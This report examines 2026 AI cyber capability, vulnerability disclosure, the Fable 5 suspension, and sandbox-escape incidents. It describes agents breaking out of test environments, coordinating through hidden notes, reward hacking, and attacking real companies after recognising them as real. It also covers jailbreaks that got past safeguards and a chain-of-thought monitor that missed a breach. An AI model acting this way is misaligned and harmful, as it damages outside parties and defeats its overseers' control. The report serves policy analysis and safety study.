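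These companies could assign paid staff to repair their own products, but open-source projects often depend on volunteers. Many of these projects were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75.

Anthropic also keeps a public dashboard that counts flaws of all severity levels in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded its figures for reports and patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) later published the November counts.

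| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the models, including unchecked findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over five months, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day, and maintainers patched about three flaws a day.

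In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90-day window, it was probably undercounting patches, and maintainers were overloaded. By November, the first explanation largely no longer applied. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, fewer than two in five of those reports would have led to a patch.

Some of the backlog probably consists of false alarms, however, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the reports in the May total without checking them first, at the maintainers' request. The dashboard also counts findings from other Claude models, but it doesn't measure how many users have installed the patches.

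Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, raised further doubts about the numbers. Almost five months into the programme, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard with the ledger in which Anthropic lists individual findings. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while the ledger showed 202 as fixed and another 245 as withdrawn. Anthropic's figures show that patching lagged far behind discovery, but not exactly how far.

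### How exceptional was the model?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and flatly denied its premise that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. He also objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Without those details, his own claim is hard to verify too.

Some evidence suggests that others could find the same flaws. VulnCheck points to a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity counted 18 flaws in the ledger that were already patched when Anthropic reported them. Anthropic advised organisations without access to Mythos Preview to use public models, which it said could probably find many hundreds of flaws in their software.

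A smaller or open model might well reproduce a published finding, but recognising a flaw in a few lines of code that someone has already singled out is much easier than finding it among millions. A fair comparison would give both models the whole program and the same budget, and count false alarms as well as successes.

Anthropic's better reply is that it worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). The gap between 2 and 181 Firefox exploits is large, and AISI's tests independently put Mythos Preview ahead of other models in April. The lead was probably short. AISI found in July that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, which suggests that open models would match the April version between August and November.

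The charge of exaggeration is stronger for severity. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed that 91% were real, but only 62% were high or critical. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. He also cites the maintainer of curl, a common tool for transferring data, who received five findings from Mythos. One was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

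No wave of attacks had followed by the summer. VulnCheck (2026) reported that Glasswing had produced 126 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities in the first half of the year, and that attackers were known to have exploited one of them. According to Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence firm, most AI-enabled attacks observed in that period added to existing methods instead of replacing them. These findings can't settle whether the danger was exaggerated, because few attackers would have been able to use Mythos Preview while Anthropic restricted it, so there would have been little exploitation even if the danger was real.

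In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi defends the decision by contrasting it with OpenAI's delay of GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless. He argues that OpenAI acted on a general worry about machine-written text, while Anthropic was responding to a specific danger. He is right about that difference, but his prediction that attackers would get exploits for essentially all the software on Earth goes well beyond what AISI and the other testers found.

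### Who gets the advantage

Withholding a model from the public while sharing it with partners lets the partners secure their products months before smaller competitors can. Several of these partners were already among the richest technology companies in the world. The June expansion added about 150 organisations, in fields such as power, water and healthcare, and brought the total to about 200. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, so outsiders could not judge the selection. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, a repost of a TechCrunch story, lists only countries friendly to the United States.

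Anthropic's defence is that these organisations protect many others. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a small clinic that runs Windows benefits without using the model. But those fixes don't protect the booking system that a local contractor wrote for the clinic, and nobody in the programme is likely to examine that system.

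Anthropic accepted that access was too narrow. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, roughly a thousand times as many as had them. It had also suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such projects, which would mean the developer no longer chose the partners. On 6 October, Anthropic opened a larger programme with three levels of access and moved the Glasswing partners into it. Security teams can apply to the programme, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

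## Claude Fable 5 is released, then suspended after a government directive

Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available on 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Mythos Preview, a model of the same class. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic shut it off for everyone until 1 July. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the directive was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

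### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to Glasswing partners, for defensive work. Everyone else could buy Fable 5, which has misuse classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

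For cyber requests, the classifiers broadly follow the plan Anthropic made in April for a general release. They should block malware and exploit development. They should also block penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points), because Anthropic does not yet have good enough controls to limit it to legitimate security staff. Requests for debugging or installing patches should go through.

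Searching for flaws falls in between. After the model returned, Anthropic said it wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find, while letting it find easier ones. But it also blocked many of the easier searches as a safety margin. The argument over the suspension was largely about whether it mattered if someone got the model to do those easier searches despite the block.

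### The evidence for the safeguards

Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet built the safeguards such a release needed. A week later, it said its own safeguards were robust enough. It made that judgement itself and published no threshold for the safeguards to meet.

Anthropic supported its decision with several tests. In one, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyber tasks, though nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. In a harder test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short offensive task and could rewind the conversation whenever a classifier blocked it. The attacker succeeded in 5.4% of cases with Fable 5 and 56.6% with Opus 4.8, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server.

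Outsiders also tried to break the safeguards. A public bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, but participants found two jailbreaks that worked for specific tasks. An outside partner, which Anthropic did not name, found that Fable 5 never complied with a harmful cyber request made in a single message, even when the tester used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

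The least reassuring result came from AISI, which made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. The bug bounty was also small compared with the model's audience. Anthropic later described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and a thousand attackers would put in a thousand hours of effort in a single hour.

Anthropic wanted its safeguards, which it never claimed were unbreakable, to make jailbreaks so slow and expensive that it could detect them before anyone used them on a large scale. It began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, partly to help detect jailbreaks. The case for release therefore depended on how quickly Anthropic would notice an attack, but the results it highlighted measured how often the classifiers blocked one.

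### Three days from release to shutdown

Accounts of what alarmed the government differ. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* attributes the directive to a jailbreak published on X on 10 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) instead names a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud service. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, a newsletter from a US non-profit, says only that Amazon's findings "reportedly" prompted the decision.

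Press coverage may have conflated two separate jailbreaks. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic responded to a researcher's public claim of a jailbreak by saying that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. In its account of the Amazon report, by contrast, Anthropic confirmed that the technique worked.

The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department. It invoked national security authorities and export controls, but neither Anthropic's statement nor the firm's note identifies the statute or regulation. It suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

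US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, called a "deemed export", even if that person is in the United States. The directive did not bar US citizens from using the two models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore disabled both models for all customers that evening.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the jailbreak to consist essentially of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. It argued that if everyone had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, this would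 "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Eighteen days later, Anthropic gave a fuller account of the Amazon report. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities, and in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. The company then ran the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

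If those results are right, Amazon's researchers could have got everything they gained from Fable 5 elsewhere. However, Anthropic ran this comparison in its own defence, and it covers only the flaws in the report. The same technique might have found something more serious in other code.

### How the model came back

The Next Web reported that by 15 June Anthropic had sent senior staff to Washington to negotiate with Commerce officials. The Miami Herald said co-founder Tom Brown and head of public policy Sarah Heck were leading the talks. It described choosing them as a way to reduce friction with an administration that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly clashed with.

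In February, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Next Web suggests that such stands made the company a target, but offers no evidence that the dispute led to the directive.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes them as government organisations, but Anthropic describes them more broadly. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had produced "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

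The main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic said it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, at the cost of interrupting more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic also made commitments that went well beyond this jailbreak:

- It will give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help them.
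- It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for testing frontier models.

Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, so the government appears to have made the formal decision. The technical judgement came at least partly from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the new safeguards and the ones in place when the government issued the directive, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

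Outsiders have few ways to check this. The Center for AI Safety wrote that, shortly before the suspension, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

The remedy also fits the order poorly. If the Amazon technique posed little danger, withdrawing a product worldwide for 18 days was disproportionate. If it showed that the safeguards were generally weak, blocking that one technique would not have been enough, since AISI had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak with a different method. The government may have valued the wider commitments more than the new classifier, but it did not publish its terms for lifting the controls.

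### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of any agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 to 4. As Anthropic describes it, testers score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
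- How many kinds of target or attack does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- How easily could an attacker learn the technique?

The sum of the scores determines the level. Reviewers can raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they cannot lower it. If the answer to the first question is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0 overall.

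Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have scored highly. The same output would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

By this standard, the Amazon jailbreak would probably score 0, since every other model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit. That score is weak evidence, because one party to the dispute led the drafting of the standard after the event. The reasoning also has a weakness for decisions about pauses, because the same ability scores lower as other companies release stronger models, even if defenders have not fixed the flaws it can find.

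### Customers and critics

The suspension affected anyone whose software relied on the two models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify every internal tool that might call either model, including tools that switch automatically to the newest model. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available, but the firm warned that companies moving work to a substitute might need to recheck contracts and data rules.

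Subscribers lost most of an introductory offer that included Fable 5 in paid plans for the 14 days to 22 June, because the shutdown came on the fourth day. When the model returned, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, which Anthropic extended to 12 July after complaints. Some subscribers said the model had become worse, refusing basic biology questions and restricting coding more than before. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding requests now went to Opus 4.8.

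Users had already complained that Anthropic downgraded some requests without telling them. They saw a notice when Opus 4.8 took over a cyber or biology request, but not when they asked about building advanced AI. *Behold Mythos!*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Fable 5 gave degraded answers to requests about building advanced AI. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic had planned to keep this limit hidden but changed course after a backlash. The company said it was worried about speeding up AI development, while critics suspected it of hindering competitors.

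A hidden downgrade also makes a safeguard harder to evaluate. A researcher who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguard downgraded the response, and a customer may rely on work that is worse than it looks.

Outside commentators judged the suspension itself differently. The Center for AI Safety criticised Anthropic's position, not the government's. It argued that because Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, the government could have grounds to step in if people could easily bypass them. This argument depends on the bypass unlocking the dangerous abilities, and the published evidence about Amazon's technique suggests that it did not.

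*Fable's Return and Fallout* questioned whether governments should intervene in releases and called for a predictable process if they do. It warned that ad hoc decisions could discourage investment and push other countries to build their own models. The article disclosed that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, sits on Amazon's board.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law requiring the process to be transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

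### What changes when the order comes from outside

In April, Anthropic could examine its own test results, choose which uses to stop and revise its decision later. In June, it had to act within hours on a letter with no explanation of the problem. Speed can be an advantage, since waiting for a full report would have been reckless if somebody had published a jailbreak that let anyone break into banks. A company also has strong reasons to play down a fault in a product it launched three days earlier, while the government has no sales to protect. But an authority that acts before sharing its evidence makes it harder for the developer to find and fix the fault.

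Because the directive relied on export controls, its scope matched the danger poorly. It barred a security engineer in London from using Fable 5 but not a criminal with a US passport. It also covered Mythos 5, whose users were vetted defenders. They did not need a jailbreak because Anthropic had already lifted the model's cyber safeguards for them, yet they lost the tool because of a weakness in Fable 5. The directive apparently did not cover Mythos Preview, although Anthropic considered it roughly as capable as Mythos 5.

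In its statements, Anthropic mentions no hearing before the directive and no route of appeal afterwards. Complying while it negotiated put the company in a weak position, because it lost customers every day without an agreement. A government with that advantage can ask for concessions that have little to do with the original fault. A published condition for lifting the controls would limit this. For example, the Commerce Department could have promised to lift them within two days of a named laboratory confirming that the technique no longer worked.

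### Which authorities can stop a release

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that gave the government no power to block a model. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) explains that the order told agencies to design a voluntary scheme by 1 August. Under the scheme, developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to selected "trusted partners". The Center for AI Safety describes the 30 days as running up to general release, but the law firm reads the order as placing them earlier, before the release to trusted partners.

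The order does not define a covered model. Agencies must set the threshold using classified tests of cyber capability run by the National Security Agency, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). A developer may therefore have to ask the government whether its model qualifies. Some officials had earlier compared the planned scheme to an "FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines. But the final text rules out any mandatory licence or clearance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

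Developers may not feel that participation is optional in practice. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes OpenAI's July release of its GPT-5.6 models as following a "government-mandated" preview. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is also voluntary. The government stopped Fable 5 using its export control power, which the order neither created nor removed. That power covers only foreign access, so a developer that could verify users' nationality might keep serving US citizens under an identical directive.

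State laws rely mainly on disclosure and penalties. California's Senate Bill 53 lets the attorney general seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but not order a model off the market. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the ban, and the law takes effect in January 2027. Latham & Watkins wrote in early June that Illinois had just passed its own bill, SB 315. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act that would require independent audits of frontier developers and override local laws on AI development.

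Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a month after Fable 5 returned.

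The Act also gives developers protections that Anthropic lacked in June. The Commission may hold talks before making a request, and it can accept binding commitments instead of a withdrawal. Developers normally get at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases. The Act's market restrictions apply only within the EU, so the developer could still sell the model elsewhere.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers the first responsibility for stopping a model that is too risky. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta declined. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk they will accept from several dangers, including offensive cyber capability, and may develop, release or use a model only while its risks stay within those limits.

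If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, signatories must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. They must also strengthen its safeguards and assess the risk again before going ahead. But each company defines acceptable risk for itself, so two signatories could test equally dangerous models and only one would have to stop.

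## Training and testing stop after the July 2026 break-ins

On 21 July 2026, almost three weeks after Fable 5 returned, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and the agents had left the test. The break-in did not involve a jailbroken product or stolen weights. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Both companies stopped some of their testing and training.

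### How the agents got out

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each of which requires a model to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI ran it without the usual misuse safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Each agent worked alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but the sandboxes shared an internal server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents found unknown flaws in that server, reached the internet through it and used it to leave notes for one another.

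The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Agents stuck on them searched for the answers online and guessed that Hugging Face might store some. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most of the agents already had the hidden code. Many kept going for days because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

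Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took a limited amount of other private data. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access on several groups of machines.

An internal research model did most of this. It was about the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company never meant to release it. Sol, which customers could already use, played a smaller part with its safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of an outside investigation.

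### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI took nine days to learn what its agents had done. Hugging Face found the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its internal systems. A day later, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.

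It could have found out much sooner:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the package server, staff discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, closed the known routes and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

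The interruption in early July was in effect a short pause with a poor condition for ending it. OpenAI repaired the flaws that the agents had used, but agents able to find those flaws could look for others. The leaders handling the incident did not know how much the agents were communicating, although other staff had seen the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

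OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but it did not use them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its detection of this behaviour after learning what to look for.

The outside investigation does not settle how well staff handled the warnings. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, a period that leaves out the sightings in May, the decision on 27 June and the response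 on 5 July.

### Anthropic searches its own records

Anthropic began reviewing its cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the review covered 141,006 runs. The company found signs of internet access on the first day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three breaches.

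All three break-ins happened in test environments from the security firm Irregular. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environments.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of customer or business data. In all four runs, it recognised that the company was real but continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed up for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials the model then used. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was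 real.

Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the breaches. The earliest of the three dated from April, so it had gone undetected for about three months.

The US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that the company still had not said whether these were the only incidents. A week later, on 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic had missed the records in its July search and found them in August while collecting files for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

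Anthropic also changed its explanation of the breaches. In July, it had called them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, it thought that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model generally continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

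The cause of the break-ins affects what a pause has to achieve. Staff can close an open internet connection in an afternoon, but a model whose reasoning leads it to justify an attack may need different training.

### What OpenAI stopped, and in what order

OpenAI first paused some inference, which means running a model without changing it. On 20 July, it blocked ExploitGym and cut research sandboxes off from outside networks. OpenAI explained in August that it had paused inference in its research clusters for any frontier model that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. A model without such tools can describe an attack but cannot carry it out. OpenAI could also stop and restart each job separately. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly and then reviewed the jobs one by one.

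OpenAI shut down the research model behind the break-in separately. By 23 July, it believed it had stopped every job using that family of models, and it locked away the weights. On 25 July, it ended all training and inference with the model and those derived from it. But on 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

OpenAI then paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models meant for deployment. It announced the pause on 18 August without giving a start or end date. Customers could keep using finished models. The company had reason to stop training as well as testing, because attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more common during one of the runs that produced the research model, and training had rewarded some of them. A better sandbox might contain such a model, but further training could still teach it to try to escape.

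OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August. Before starting it, the company could use smaller runs to check how the models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Four kinds of protection had to improve before work resumed:

- **Isolation of workloads.** Code written by a model now has to run in a stronger sandbox, separated from the machine underneath it.
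- **Network controls.** For high-risk work, OpenAI requires two separate layers, so that an agent that breaks through one does not reach the internet.
- **Monitoring.** Automated systems must follow the reasoning and actions of every model at Sol's level or above during RL training and tests with tools, and their alerts can lead staff to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the inference it monitors.
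- **Alignment evidence.** OpenAI wants stronger evidence throughout training that a model does what its developers intend and stays within its permissions.

An engineer can check whether the first three are in place. The fourth is harder to judge, and OpenAI did not publish a pass mark. It did report one relevant test, in which it used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but the test was modelled on a known incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in a situation nobody has thought to test. OpenAI also did not name the person or committee that approved the restart on 28 August.

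OpenAI's second reason for pausing training was early evidence that Astra might be Critical. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". According to Fortune, OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic restarted its internal cyber evaluations after a brief pause. Outside partners' tests of unreleased models took longer to resume, but had done so by 31 August, when the company published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

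Before the internal tests resumed, Anthropic built a classifier that watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its high-risk cyber tests into stronger sandboxes and searched recent transcripts for other escapes. It found misconfigurations that models had used, but no further harm to outside systems.

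Partners testing unreleased models with reduced safeguards had to commit to running sandboxes without internet access by default and verifying this before each evaluation. They must also have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision, state which systems it may touch, and monitor it while it works. They must confirm that every task has a solution, which would have removed one of the main pressures behind the Hugging Face break-in.

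Anthropic paused the higher-risk RL environments it used to train unreleased models. An RL environment is a practice task together with the software in which the model attempts it. One training run mixes many environments, so the company could remove the risky ones and train on the rest. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pause in the training of unreleased models, which sounds broader than what Anthropic did.

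That pause lasted several weeks. Anthropic used it to build a second classifier, designed so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed human review and others needed an updated classifier.

An Anthropic experiment supports stopping use of the environments themselves. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

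Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This started in early April, after the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported it alongside the August measures. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic's post does not list the criteria.

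That month, Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults and required each one it repaired to pass a new review. So the company had already spent months on security and training when it found the breaches, but it had paid too little attention to evaluations, especially those in partners' environments.

### The two companies compared

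| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Testing stopped | ExploitGym and tool-using inference in research clusters, from 20 July; jobs returned one at a time | All cyber evaluations, from 23 July; internal ones returned first, external ones by 31 August |
| Training stopped | RL on models meant for deployment, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August | Higher-risk RL environments, for several weeks; some still paused on 31 August |
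| Disclosure | Break-in on 21 July; training pause on 18 August | Breaches and evaluation stop on 30 July; training pause on 31 August |
| Exit conditions | Isolation, network controls, monitoring and alignment evidence | Blocking classifiers, stronger sandboxes, partners' commitments and review of some environments |
| Outside review | METR and Redwood Research, six days on site, limited to one week of events | METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from other periods |

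OpenAI stopped whole training runs, while Anthropic removed parts of its own. Neither company published enough to show how much training it lost, so it is hard to say which pause was larger.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the public about their breaches much sooner than about their training pauses. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training. Outsiders could not check either pause while it was under way.

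The exit conditions also did not require the companies to finish their investigations. OpenAI restarted its largest run two days after publishing its technical report, which said that it was still reviewing how staff had responded to the early signs. Anthropic resumed most RL before it published its revised explanation in September, although Casar had asked whether the company would hold back comparable training until METR finished its review. Anthropic's new classifiers partly address this concern because the company found that they reliably detect the behaviour from the breaches, even without a full explanation of its cause. Its separate monitors, which read the chain of thought afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 breach because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated.

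Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) accused both companies of professing support for a slowdown while they continued building models. Both did continue, but OpenAI says the security work caused great cost and delay. Neither company has provided figures, so readers can't check that claim.

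### Harm before any release

Withholding a product would not have prevented these break-ins. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage, and Anthropic was running its regular pre-release tests on the Claude models.

In one respect, the models were more dangerous in testing than they would have been in customers' hands. OpenAI found that its product's standard instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents. These are the companies' own tests, but such a gap is unsurprising because evaluators deliberately remove safeguards, so developers learn how dangerous a model is when it is least restrained.

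Rules that apply only at release, such as Google's safeguard requirements for cyber misuse, do not cover training and testing. A rule meant to prevent break-ins like those in July would have to cover test environments, including those built by other companies.

Suspending cyber evaluations also creates a risk if training continues, because the model may cross a capability threshold while nobody is measuring. The developer can pause both, or make the tests safe quickly and resume them first. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved jobs into its new environments.

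### Whether a pause after an incident comes too late

OpenAI's agents had already taken Hugging Face's data before the company stopped any training or testing. Nolan quotes a commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who hoped that next time companies would pause before a loss of control. A more capable model might do irreversible damage. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

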